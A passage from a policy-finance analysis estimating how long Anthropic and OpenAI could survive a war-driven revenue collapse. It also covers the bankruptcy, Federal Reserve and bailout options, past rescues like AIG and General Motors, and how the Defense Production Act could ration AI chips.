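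The share sale made a large difference. Anthropic had not yet sold any of those shares on November 17, the date of its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). If a war had closed the markets that week and Anthropic's revenue had halved, it would have had 20 months of cash.

Several simplifications affect the figures slightly. The bill will probably rise gradually rather than jump in October 2027, which would add two or three months in each war case. Interest on the cash would add a little more. But the money could also run out sooner, because the schedule excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic might have to pay under deals with no fixed price, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic stops its short-notice rentals of extra computers. It spent $5.0 billion on these in the third quarter, and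 they cost more than long-term capacity, so they would be the obvious thing to cut once it had fewer customers to serve.

Anthropic could stretch its cash further by canceling its contract with SpaceX as soon as the terms allow. If the payments stopped by the end of June 2027, Anthropic would save $3.1 billion a month until the contract's original end in May 2029, or about $71 billion. This assumes that the payment schedule counts the contract in full. If revenue fell by half, the savings would make Anthropic's cash last eight months longer.

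Anthropic could also pay some of its chip rent with debt. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it may give Broadcom up to $42 billion of convertible notes in place of cash, with the interest added to the debt. If Anthropic could use the whole amount, it would gain five months, and the two measures together would give it nearly four years. However, Broadcom would have to survive without that cash while also backing the loans that paid for many of the chips. Under the same exhibits, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. The calculation leaves that money out because a company that had just lost half its customers' spending would very likely miss those targets.

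### OpenAI's runway

OpenAI doesn't publish its accounts, and press reports cover its cash only up to the spring. It had $73 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March 2026, up from $40 billion three months earlier, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Ran Through $3.7 Billion in Q1 2026*. Because it burned $3.7 billion in that quarter, it must have taken in about $37 billion of new money. The other $85 billion or so of its $122 billion funding round may have arrived later, may come in installments or may depend on conditions.

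OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, so about $41 billion of this fell after March. Subtracting the $41 billion from $73 billion and adding the $11 billion it reportedly raised in November gives about $43 billion at the end of the year. If the other $85 billion had arrived, the figure would be about $128 billion. The gap between these estimates is the largest uncertainty in the calculation.

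OpenAI's fixed costs are not public either, but adding its cash burn to its revenue gives its total spending. For the last nine months of 2026, this comes to about $7.8 billion a month. Its plan for 2027, with $105 billion of revenue and $40 billion of burn, implies $12.1 billion a month. At the end of September, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, or $4.2 billion a month. The lower end of each range below assumes $43 billion in cash, and the upper end assumes $128 billion.

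| Fall in revenue | Spending stays at the 2026 rate | Spending rises as planned for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 to 27 months | 5 to 14 months |
| 50% | 8 to 22 months | 4 to 13 months |
| 80% | 6 to 18 months | 4 to 11 months |

Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* mentions another report that put annualized revenue at $70 billion. If that were right, the longest runway in the table would grow by about ten months, but the shortest would hardly change.

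OpenAI would therefore run out of money sooner than Anthropic in all of these cases, possibly within half a year, because of its losses. Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. The Financial Times figure of $13.5 billion for the loss, which Dina quotes, includes pay in shares. Anthropic came close to breaking even in the same quarter.

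OpenAI's cash burn for 2026 is already about 80 percent above its forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). In July the company told investors to expect a burn of $278 billion between 2026 and 2030, alongside $856 billion of spending on computing, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Even if that forecast holds, OpenAI will need to raise more money from investors several times before the end of the decade. It also has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive even in good times and could make it impossible in a panic.

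OpenAI might last much longer if it cut training. An older forecast, reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI adds 111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, had it spending around $65 billion on training models in 2027. If OpenAI could avoid all of that, its planned spending would fall from $12.1 billion to $6.7 billion a month. With revenue halved, it could then last 9 to 28 months instead of 4 to 13. This is the most it could gain, because Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have signed long-term contracts to supply the computing and would still want to be paid. The actual saving depends on cancellation terms that OpenAI hasn't published.

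### Could the labs use their cash?

The formula assumes that the rest of the economy keeps working while a lab spends its cash, which probably wouldn't be true in a war over Taiwan. If chip production stopped, much of the capacity that Anthropic has ordered for 2028 and later might never arrive. Some of its suppliers may bill only for what they deliver. Nscale's contract, for example, charges only for capacity that Anthropic has received and accepted. Anthropic would then be closer to the third column of its table, where the compute bill stays at $5.9 billion a month and its cash would last 54 months if revenue halved. The kind of war that would most damage the industry's growth could therefore help a lab survive longer, though as a smaller company than its investors paid for, with older chips and perhaps no way to train a much larger model.

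Part of that relief depends on unpublished contract terms. Contracts often excuse suppliers from delivering in a war, and Anthropic's may or may not excuse it from paying. A supplier with intact data centers could insist on its minimum payments even if Anthropic had no use for the machines.

Inflation would reduce what $245 billion can buy, but the harm would be limited because most of Anthropic's spending is already fixed in dollars. If prices doubled and Anthropic could double what it charged, the same compute bill would take half as large a share of its revenue. Wages would rise, as would any electricity costs that suppliers pass on. The danger is that the government might freeze prices, as the United States did in the Second World War, or that customers might refuse to pay more.

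A freeze in the banking system is the quicker threat. Federal insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, so almost none of a lab's bank deposits would be insured. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, technology companies spent a weekend unsure whether they could pay their staff, until the government guaranteed all the deposits. A lab can reduce this risk by holding short-term government debt, which is the last thing Washington would let fail, but it still needs a working bank to turn that debt into wages. Being cut off for a few weeks would be survivable if suppliers agreed to wait. (A war that destroys the banks themselves is a different problem.)

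Stopping training would save Anthropic little unless it found another use for the chips, because it would still owe most of the compute bill. Before a war, Anthropic had more customers than it could serve, so it could have sold the freed capacity immediately. If war halved demand, it would need a new buyer, most likely the government. With half its revenue gone, Anthropic would earn about 48 cents for each dollar of committed compute in 2027, compared with $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40 cents at the start of 2025. It survived the low ratio in 2025 because investors covered the difference, which they wouldn't do in a war.

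Creditors also might not wait for the cash to run out. By early 2027 anyone could calculate from the figures above that a lab with half its revenue couldn't pay its bills through 2030. American commercial law often lets suppliers and equipment lessors who reasonably doubt that a customer will pay demand assurance of payment, and suspend their own performance until they get it. Cloud companies might ask for deposits, and customers might leave a lab they expected to fail. Managers might want to renegotiate while they still had $200 billion to offer. The runway is therefore best read as the longest a lab could hold out without help, and the lab could lose its independence well before then.

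### Would a financial collapse ruin each lab?

The idea that closed markets would quickly ruin Anthropic was plausible in early November but is much weaker now. A closure as long as the one in 1914 would cost it between $14 billion and $28 billion in the three war cases, or at most a ninth of its cash. Anthropic would run out of cash only if it lost most of its revenue and stayed cut off from investors for more than two years. In a conventional war, it seems more likely to face another problem first, such as a chip shortage, an attack on its data centers or an order from Washington.

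OpenAI fits the idea better. If it has the smaller amount of cash and keeps spending as planned, a four-month closure could leave it nearly out of money. With the larger amount and a quick freeze on new spending, it could last well over a year, longer than the markets stayed shut in 1914 or 2022. Outsiders cannot tell which case applies, though OpenAI's managers would know.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division have no separate runway because their parent companies fund them. Their work on frontier models would depend on whether a parent short of money kept paying for it.

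xAI's position depends partly on Anthropic's. If Anthropic cancelled its contract to save money, SpaceX would lose up to $37 billion a year of expected income, but it would get back a large amount of working computing power at a time when nobody could buy new chips. It could probably find another tenant, though perhaps one that paid less.

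## Who would rescue a failing lab?

A lab that ran short of cash would first ask the companies it owes money to wait for payment. If they refused, it could seek protection from a bankruptcy court, and the government might put in money at any point. These routes can overlap. In 2009 General Motors went through bankruptcy with the US Treasury as its main lender, and the business left bankruptcy less than six weeks later with the Treasury as its largest owner.

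### Help from suppliers

The easiest way for a supplier to help is to let the lab pay late. This costs a cloud company little if it has no other tenant for the machines, but it has lenders and electricity bills of its own, and some suppliers couldn't wait long. The price of insuring a company's debt against default roughly indicates which ones. *KI-Schulden* (2026), a German comparison of these prices, reports that in late November, insuring CoreWeave's debt for five years cost 13.1 percent of the insured sum per year, against 5 percent for SoftBank, 3.6 percent for Oracle and less than 1 percent for Google's parent, Alphabet. Few people trade this insurance, so a handful of deals can move the price. Still, OpenAI relies on Oracle and SoftBank, while Anthropic's largest suppliers include Google and Amazon, which could afford to wait much longer.

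CoreWeave is more likely to need a rescue than to offer one. Its third-quarter interest bill was $846 million, four times its operating income, according to Protos' *Bond traders predicted CoreWeave crash a month early* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer and CoreWeave investor Nvidia, said in October that CoreWeave needed no backstop. That same day, the insurance market implied a 60 percent chance that it would default, according to Stanciuc's *Nvidia's Huang says CoreWeave needs no backstop* (2026).

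A supplier can also take shares instead of money, as Broadcom could under the convertible notes that Anthropic may give it. Anthropic's valuation on its first day of trading implies about 18 billion shares. If Broadcom converted the full $42 billion at the agreed discount while the shares stood at $83, it would own about 3 percent of the company. If the shares had fallen by 90 percent, it would own about a quarter. Even that wouldn't give Broadcom control, since the founders' special voting shares, as thezvi reads the prospectus, let them largely run Anthropic indefinitely. A supplier that wanted control would have to get the founders to give up those votes in return for further help.

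The last step is to buy the whole lab. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. According to Reuters' *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, which gave them about a fifth of the combined company. Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) describes xAI as having billions of dollars of debt and little revenue, much of it from Elon Musk's other companies. The deal shows that a buyer can pay for a lab with shares instead of cash, which would be useful when capital markets are closed. But it is a poor guide to the price, because Musk ran both companies and SpaceX could still expect to sell shares to the public. Google or Microsoft would have no reason to be so generous to a competitor's shareholders during a war.

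A hyperscaler might not need to buy the company. In March 2024 Microsoft paid Inflection, a small lab, about $650 million, mostly for a license to its models, and hired most of its staff. Inflection survived but stopped competing at the frontier. A similar deal with a larger lab could be quick, though the lab's creditors would object to being left with an empty company, and a bankruptcy court can reverse a sale that an insolvent company made for too little money. Competition law would make an outright purchase harder. It makes an exception for failing firms, but only if the firm has looked for a buyer that would do less harm to competition. With the markets shut, there might be no such buyer.

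### What a bankruptcy court would do

Chapter 11 of the US bankruptcy code lets a company keep operating while it deals with its debts. As soon as it files, an automatic stay prevents creditors from collecting old debts or taking back property without the judge's permission. The managers usually stay in charge and can borrow new money that ranks ahead of old unsecured debts. They try to agree on a plan with creditors, who typically accept shares in place of their claims. If the company can't last until a plan is agreed, it can ask the judge to approve a quick sale of the business, free of its old debts.

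Chapter 11 would help a lab most by letting it choose which contracts to keep. A bankrupt company can keep a contract if it makes up the missed payments, or it can reject the contract. The supplier then has a claim for damages, but this ranks with the other unsecured debts and might be paid only a small fraction of its value. The supplier usually also has to subtract whatever it can earn by renting the machines to someone else. Anthropic's promise of at least $110 billion to Amazon could become such a claim. Since commitments like these account for most of a lab's future bills, a bankrupt lab might have far lower running costs than a solvent one. Suppliers know this, which should make them more willing to renegotiate before a lab files for bankruptcy.

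The lab would still have to pay on time for any computers it kept using, and most of the machines would stay outside the bankruptcy because other companies, such as CoreWeave, own them. According to *הימורים על פשיטת רגל*, an article in the Israeli newspaper Globes, CoreWeave was about to borrow $4.5 billion at 7 to 7.5 percent, secured on chips that Meta will use, while its bonds yielded about 18 percent. Lenders evidently trust the chips and Meta's contract more than they trust CoreWeave. If a lab rejected a lease, lenders with this kind of security would have the first claim on the machines.

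The court could sell the bankrupt company's model weights along with its code and brand. But the buyer might not be the only one with the right to use the weights. Under an agreement of October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and had rights to its models and products through 2032. Bankruptcy law lets the holder of a license to trade secrets or copyrights keep using them even if the bankrupt company rejects the license. Microsoft could therefore probably keep running OpenAI's existing models whoever bought the company, which would make OpenAI worth less to other buyers.

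A failing lab can't sell its engineers. Their shares would probably be worthless after a bankruptcy filing, and competitors with money would try to hire them the same day. Customers could leave almost as quickly, so the lab couldn't spend a year in court. A quick sale is possible if a buyer is waiting. In 2008 a court took five days to approve the sale of Lehman Brothers' American brokerage to Barclays.

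A bankruptcy judge looks mainly for the best price. After the crypto exchange FTX went bankrupt, its estate sold nearly 8 percent of Anthropic in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, and the largest block went to a company owned by Abu Dhabi. The US government can block a foreign buyer from taking control of a company on national security grounds, and it would surely do so if a hostile state bid for a whole lab. The government has no such power over American bidders, so the lab's model weights might go to a company with a much weaker safety record.

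Protos reports that bettors on the prediction site Polymarket gave OpenAI and Anthropic the same 9 percent chance of declaring bankruptcy by 2027. OpenAI would run out of cash much sooner than Anthropic, so few of the bettors had probably looked closely at the accounts.

In a war, the hard part of Chapter 11 would be finding a lender to fund the lab while it reorganized. Private lenders wouldn't fund General Motors in 2009, when credit was scarce, so the Treasury lent it about $30 billion. A lab in the same position would have to borrow from either its own suppliers or the state.

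### What the Federal Reserve could lend

Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act allows the Fed, the US central bank, to lend to companies other than banks in "unusual and exigent circumstances". In September 2008 the Fed used this power to offer $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed hundreds of billions of dollars of other companies' debt. The Fed acted within a day or so and needed no vote in Congress.

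The Fed can only lend, however, and only against collateral. It can't buy a company's shares or make a loan that it expects to lose. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, said the Fed let Lehman Brothers fail the day before the AIG loan because Lehman lacked enough collateral, though the economist Laurence Ball has since argued that it had enough. Within days it was clear that many banks needed new capital more than loans. Only Congress can authorize such spending, so the Treasury asked it for $700 billion. The House of Representatives refused on September 29, share prices fell by almost 9 percent, and the House agreed on October 3.

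Congress changed section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act in 2010 so that the Fed couldn't repeat the AIG loan. The Fed may now lend only through programs open to many borrowers, with the Treasury secretary's approval, and never to an insolvent company. Its rules require at least five eligible borrowers and forbid a program designed to keep a particular company out of bankruptcy. A program for AI developers might barely meet the five-borrower minimum. But a lab that had stopped paying its suppliers could count as insolvent. Labs also have little collateral, since they own few machines and their models go out of date within months.

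The Fed's 2020 pandemic programs would also have excluded the independent labs. The Fed offered to buy new bonds only from companies that had an investment-grade rating when the crisis began, and Anthropic doesn't have one. It based its loans to medium-sized companies on their past earnings, so a company that lost money could borrow nothing. Unless Congress changed the rules, the Fed would mostly help the labs indirectly, by keeping credit open to Google, Amazon and Microsoft so that they could afford to wait for their money.

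The Treasury also has the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a reserve created in the 1930s to steady the dollar, which it used in 2008 to guarantee money market funds. It could readily spend tens of billions of dollars from the fund, enough to cover a large lab's losses for a few months. A court might well question whether rescuing a lab was related to steadying the dollar.

### Five crisis rescues

| Rescue | Public money | Shares taken | Control | Exit |
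|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls-Royce, 1971 | £42 million promised in 1970, then the purchase of its engine business | 100% | Full ownership | Sold in 1987 for about £1.36 billion |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | About $191 billion | Preferred shares, and the right to buy 79.9% of the ordinary shares | A federal agency took over the powers of the boards | None by 2025 |
| AIG, 2008 | Up to about $182 billion | 79.9%, later 92% | New chief executive, limits on pay | December 2012, with a profit of about $23 billion |
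| General Motors, 2009 | About $50 billion | 61% | New chief executive and chairman, approval of the restructuring plan | December 2013, with a loss of about $11 billion |
| US passenger airlines, 2020–21 | About $54 billion, mostly grants | Rights to buy a few percent at most | No board seats, but temporary limits on layoffs, dividends and executive pay | Sold the rights in June 2024 for about $557 million |

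Rolls-Royce is the closest match to a lab. It collapsed after agreeing to develop a new jet engine for the American aircraft maker Lockheed at a fixed price, because the engine cost nearly twice what it had expected. Edward Heath's Conservative government had come to office promising not to prop up failing companies. But Rolls-Royce also made engines for the Royal Air Force, so within weeks Parliament passed a law allowing the government to buy the engine business. The government bought only that business. The receiver sold the car business separately, and the old shareholders had to wait for whatever the receiver could recover. Lockheed couldn't finish its aircraft without the engine, and that August Congress guaranteed $250 million of Lockheed's loans, by a single vote in the Senate.

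The government rescued General Motors through bankruptcy court. Congress had failed to pass a bill to help the carmakers in December 2008, so President Bush and then President Obama used money it had approved for the banks. A new company, funded by the Treasury, bought GM's good factories and brands and left behind most of the debts and unwanted plants. The Treasury then mostly stayed out of daily decisions about cars.

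Much of the money in AIG's rescue went straight to the banks that AIG owed, which the government wanted to protect more than AIG itself. AIG's former chief executive later sued over the shares the government had taken. In 2015 a judge ruled that the Fed had no authority to demand them, but awarded no damages. An appeals court then threw out the case because only AIG could have brought it, so it is still uncertain whether the Fed can take control of a borrower in return for a loan.

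Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac show how long temporary government control can last. The government took control of both companies in September 2008 to stabilize them, and it still controlled them in 2025. From 2012 the Treasury collected nearly all their profits, and by 2025 it had received far more than it had put in.

### A backstop, or a share?

In November 2025 Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, suggested that the federal government might guarantee loans for AI chips. She quickly withdrew the remark. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then wrote that the market should deal with it if the company's bets went wrong. But OpenAI had also sent the White House a letter asking for grants, loans and loan guarantees to expand industrial capacity, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and the Trump administration are negotiating a government stake*. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI,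 ruled out a federal bailout, arguing that the country had at least five leading AI companies and that others would replace any that failed. His argument is a good one for a single failure in peacetime, but in a war the same shock could hit several labs at once.

The discussion soon moved from guarantees to share purchases. The model was the government's purchase of nearly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Intel got $8.9 billion, made up of $5.7 billion in grants it had won but not yet received and $3.2 billion from a program for secure military chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). (The often-quoted figure of $11.1 billion includes earlier grants.) The government took no board seats. By April 2026 the government's stake was worth $36 billion, according to The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*,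 which must have made the idea more attractive.

In June 2026 it emerged that officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the companies voluntarily handing over shares. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) says that Altman first suggested this to Trump in 2025 and that Anthropic reportedly took no part. OpenAI proposed that each large AI developer give 5 percent of its shares to a public fund modeled on Alaska's, which pays residents a dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's 5 percent was then worth nearly $43 billion, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*.

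Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further, with a bill that would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the shares of the largest AI companies, give the government votes and board seats, and pay the returns to citizens. He argues that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so its profits shouldn't go only to a few billionaires.

Neither plan would give a lab any cash. A lab that had given away 5 percent of its shares in a good year would have no more money in the bank when capital markets closed, but the government might have a reason to help it. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be looking for insurance, including against their own struggle to become profitable. The Decoder describes the same possibility as a danger to taxpayers, because a government that owns shares in a company has a direct interest in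 rescuing it, which could create another set of firms that are too big to fail.

The objection is stronger against Sanders's plan, since a government with half the shares would lose far more in a collapse than one with 5 percent. His tax could also deter investors, who would wonder whether a second one might follow. But it would settle in advance who controls a lab after a rescue, which officials in 2008 had to work out overnight. Both plans would create the conflict of interest that Kalash warns about, and IBTimes UK points out that the government's export rules already affect Nvidia's sales abroad.

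Trump told TIME that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In November, he said it was probably not too late to take one in Nvidia. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says Nvidia doesn't need government help, according to *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (Charles, 2026). It's also unclear how the government would pay for a stake, since it has no unpaid grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares. As far as outsiders know, it has none to the labs either.

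Opposition to a bailout comes from both parties. Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, two senior House Democrats, drafted a resolution against one shortly before the midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. In it, Casar (2026) rejects emergency Fed loans, use of the Exchange Stabilization Fund, capital and debt guarantees. He wants insolvent AI companies to go through ordinary bankruptcy. *Adam Schiff Just Sent AI Companies a Pretty Harsh Message* (Charles, 2026) reports that Senator Schiff has also urged Congress to refuse bailouts. On the right, Horowitz argues in *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* that national security can't justify unlimited aid to every company that borrowed too much.

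Some critics think a covert rescue has already begun. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, borrows law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt bailouts, such as cash and guarantees, and covert ones, such as looser rules or tax relief. It counts the permitting bill as covert, along with a White House move to limit companies' liability for cyberattacks. Neither measure would do much for a lab that couldn't pay its bills next month.

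Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A plain bailout would struggle to pass. So would Sanders's tax, because Trump could veto it and the committee Sanders expects to chair doesn't write tax law. But opponents of a bailout object to rescuing companies from a bubble. Casar's resolution would deny help to firms that fail because of stress "within the artificial intelligence market", and a lab ruined by a war could argue that its failure had a different cause. Congress was much more generous to the airlines in March 2020 than to the banks in 2008, largely because nobody blamed the airlines for the virus.

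### Which kind of help would each lab get?

The state took control when one company was in trouble mainly because of its own decisions, its failure threatened something the government couldn't do without, and no private buyer would take it on. That describes Rolls-Royce, AIG and General Motors, and roughly Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The airlines got money with few conditions because the shock came from outside, hit the whole industry and looked temporary. These are only a few cases, and frightened officials settled most of them in a hurry, so the pattern is only a rough guide.

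Companies failed when their work could continue without a rescue. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress quickly gave the airlines $5 billion in cash and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The board that handed out the guarantees turned down United Airlines in December 2002. United went into Chapter 11 and kept flying there for more than three years. (Lehman is the exception, since its failure did enormous damage that officials had underestimated.)

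Being important to defense didn't guarantee a company easy terms. In 2020 Congress set aside $17 billion to lend to companies critical to national security, and most people expected Boeing to take much of it. Boeing's chief executive didn't want the government as a shareholder, so once the Fed had calmed the markets, the company sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors instead. The fund's largest loan, $700 million, went to a trucking company that carried military freight, and the Treasury took almost 30 percent of its shares. A lab could borrow privately as Boeing did only if the bond market was open.

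A war would at first put the labs in the position of the airlines. Every company would lose access to the markets at once, and Congress might pass a broad package that gave cloud companies and labs loans or grants with light conditions. A severe pandemic would resemble 2020 even more closely. Anthropic would hardly need the money in the first year, and members of Congress would notice that it still had $200 billion in the bank.

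OpenAI could be in trouble within months, while Google, Meta and Anthropic were still operating. Sacks's argument would then apply almost exactly, and the government could let the company fail as long as someone kept its models running. Microsoft is the obvious candidate to run them, since it already has the license and the data centers. A purchase by Microsoft, before or during bankruptcy, therefore looks somewhat more likely than a Treasury rescue.

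The finances of OpenAI's suppliers could change that. Since 2023, 14 deals in the AI industry have together involved about $300 billion of share purchases and $650 billion of debt, according to International Monetary Fund figures quoted by Horowitz, who adds that Nvidia alone could owe up to $118 billion on guarantees. If OpenAI's failure threatened to bring down Oracle or a large lender, officials would be under pressure to act. They might still help the creditors and leave OpenAI to the court, which would be cheaper than keeping it running on its present contracts. If OpenAI kept to its planned spending for 2027 but had only half its revenue, it would lose about $10 billion a month, so every five months a rescue would cost as much as the General Motors rescue did.

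For that reason, any Treasury rescue of an independent lab would probably follow the General Motors model. The lab would file for bankruptcy, reject the computing contracts it didn't need and sell its weights, code and remaining contracts to a new company funded by the government. The old shareholders would lose nearly everything, and the Treasury would choose the new managers. Anthropic might need such a rescue two or three years into a long war, unless its suppliers had already taken it over.

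If Google or Meta asked for help, it would be as a large company with many other businesses, so the government would have little reason to demand control of its AI division in particular. SpaceX is different because the US armed forces depend on it to launch satellites. If it failed, the government might treat it as Britain treated Rolls-Royce, buying the rocket business and leaving someone else to decide what to do with xAI.

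## What could defense-production orders force a lab to do?

The government might need a lab's computers even if the lab didn't need a rescue. In the first week of a war, Anthropic could still have more than $200 billion and nearly all its customers, while the Pentagon wanted the chips those customers were using. The Defense Production Act would let the president give the Pentagon's orders priority over theirs. The government wouldn't have to buy any shares, so Anthropic would keep its owners and remain responsible for its own bills.

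Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. The act had seven parts, called titles, but in 1953 Congress renewed only Titles I, III and VII, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The powers to requisition property, set prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit expired. Later amendments widened the act's definition of "national defense" to include energy, critical infrastructure and disaster response. A president can therefore use it in a pandemic, as Trump and Biden did for medical supplies.

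### The three surviving parts

Title I contains two powers. The first, the priority power, lets the government require a company to fill defense orders before its other business. The Pentagon places hundreds of thousands of these rated orders a year, and Rozenshtein notes that they regularly cover software and IT services. A company usually has 15 working days to accept or reject a rated order. It can't charge more than it charges comparable customers, and it must put the same rating on orders to its own suppliers, so the priority passes down the supply chain.

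The second is the allocation power, which lets the president divide up materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. He can control how a material is distributed among civilians only if he finds that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that the government can't otherwise get enough without badly disrupting normal trade. AI chips would probably meet that test if a war stopped production in Taiwan. But Rozenshtein cites James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, who found that the government has barely used this power since the Korean War.

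President Obama's Executive Order 13603 of 2012 divides these powers among departments. The Energy Department controls fuel and electricity, and the Commerce Department controls everything the order doesn't assign to another department, including chips and cloud computing. Before Commerce can act for a military program, the defense secretary must determine in writing that the program serves national defense.

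A company that willfully disobeys a Title I order commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000 and up to a year in prison. General sentencing law can raise the fine, but it would still be trivial for a large lab. The prison term would worry its managers more. The government can also ask a court to order compliance, and the judge can keep fining a company that still refuses.

Title III lets the government expand production by making or guaranteeing loans, promising to buy goods, and installing equipment in private plants. In 2025 the Pentagon used Title III to help finance a deal that made it the largest shareholder in MP Materials, a rare-earth mining company. In October 2026 the administration put Title III money into energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*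 (2026). A lab might qualify for a loan, but Congress has usually given the program less than $1 billion a year, while OpenAI could be losing $10 billion a month.

Title VII includes a power to demand information, which President Biden used on AI companies in October 2023. His Executive Order 14110 covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than almost any model had then used. Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. In January 2024 the White House said Commerce was using the act to collect this information. Commerce proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September but never finished it, and Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025. The order only required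 disclosure, so a lab could have reported alarming test results and released the model anyway. In a war, the same power would help officials find out who had which chips before they tried to ration them.

Title VII also lets competitors make voluntary agreements under government supervision and protects them from competition law when they do. Trump used this power for munitions makers in June 2026, during the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Labs could use a similar agreement to pool chips or share security staff after an attack.

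The last important provision, section 707, protects a company from damages for anything that results from obeying an order, even if a court later finds the order invalid. In 1976 a federal appeals court overturned an award of about $25 million to Eastern Air Lines, which had sued McDonnell Douglas for delivering jets late. McDonnell Douglas blamed the delays on military work for the Vietnam War. But section 707 doesn't cover a company's own losses. In 1996 the Supreme Court refused to make the government repay two makers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in Vietnam, for what they had spent defending and settling veterans' lawsuits.

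### Is the act still in force?

Most of the act was due to expire on September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). It is unclear whether Congress extended it in time. The energy spending in October suggests that it did, as does a plan from late that month to spend more on oil refining, described in CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026), though the government can still pay for commitments it made before a lapse. In June, Warren Davidson, a Republican congressman from Ohio, had proposed rewriting the whole act through an amendment to the annual defense bill.

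A lapse would matter less than it sounds. During the last lapse, in October and November 2025, agencies couldn't sign new rated contracts, but they could arguably place new orders under rated contracts they already had, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Section 707 and the provisions on voluntary agreements and foreign takeovers do not expire. Other statutes let the president place compulsory military orders in wartime. If war broke out during a lapse, Congress could restore Title I within days, as long as it could meet.

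### Rationing at full strength

Priorities work well when the government needs a small share of what an industry makes. If it needs most of the output, priorities can fail, as they did in 1942. The US armed forces gave so many orders the highest ratings that a high rating no longer guaranteed delivery, and factories that had received some of their materials had to wait for the rest.

The War Production Board, which ran the American war economy, replaced much of this system with the Controlled Materials Plan, announced in November 1942 and fully working by July 1943. The plan controlled only steel, copper and aluminum, since nearly every weapon needed at least one of them. Every three months, the Army, the Navy and the other claimant agencies, including one for civilian needs, estimated how much of each metal their programs would use. The board compared the total with what the mills could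 produce and gave each agency a share. The agency divided its share among its main contractors, who passed parts of theirs to subcontractors. Mills filled only orders that carried an allotment number, so an agency couldn't use more than its share.

The US government revived a similar plan in 1951 under the new Defense Production Act and ended it in 1953. A future government could ration computing power in much the same way, allocating chip-hours instead of tons. Reallocation would be easier, because a few cloud companies own most of the large data centers and can move a chip from one user to another within hours. Officials would find it harder to estimate needs, because nobody can say precisely how many chips it takes to make a model good enough for a given military task, while the Navy knew roughly how much steel a destroyer took.

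Under such a plan, a lab's training run would have to compete with weapons design, intelligence work, hospitals and banks. An agency would have to sponsor the run, and could refuse. The government could therefore strongly influence which models labs trained without owning a lab or regulating AI safety.

### An order for 40 percent of a cloud company's chips

Suppose that a cloud company has a million AI chips. It uses 300,000 for its own models, rents 400,000 to an independent lab and rents 300,000 to other customers. A war begins, and the Pentagon places a rated order for 400,000 chips. (The numbers are invented, and no court has ruled on an order like this.)

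The cloud company must displace ordinary customers if necessary to fill the Pentagon's order, but the rules don't seem to specify which ones. The rules also let a company refuse to sell things it makes only for its own use. If it has sold some of its output, it must accept rated orders up to the share it sold, which here is 70 percent. The company could therefore probably fill the whole order from the chips it rents to customers, without taking any from its own models, unless the Commerce Department directed otherwise.

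The lab's loss depends heavily on that choice. If the lab uses a third of its chips to serve customers, roughly as Anthropic does, it needs about 133,000 for that and has 267,000 for training and research.

| Who gives up chips | Chips the lab loses | Chips it keeps | Left for training and research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in proportion, including the cloud company | 160,000 | 240,000 | 107,000 |
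| All paying customers, in proportion | 229,000 | 171,000 | 38,000 |
| Other customers first | 100,000 | 300,000 | 167,000 |
| The lab first | 400,000 | None | None |

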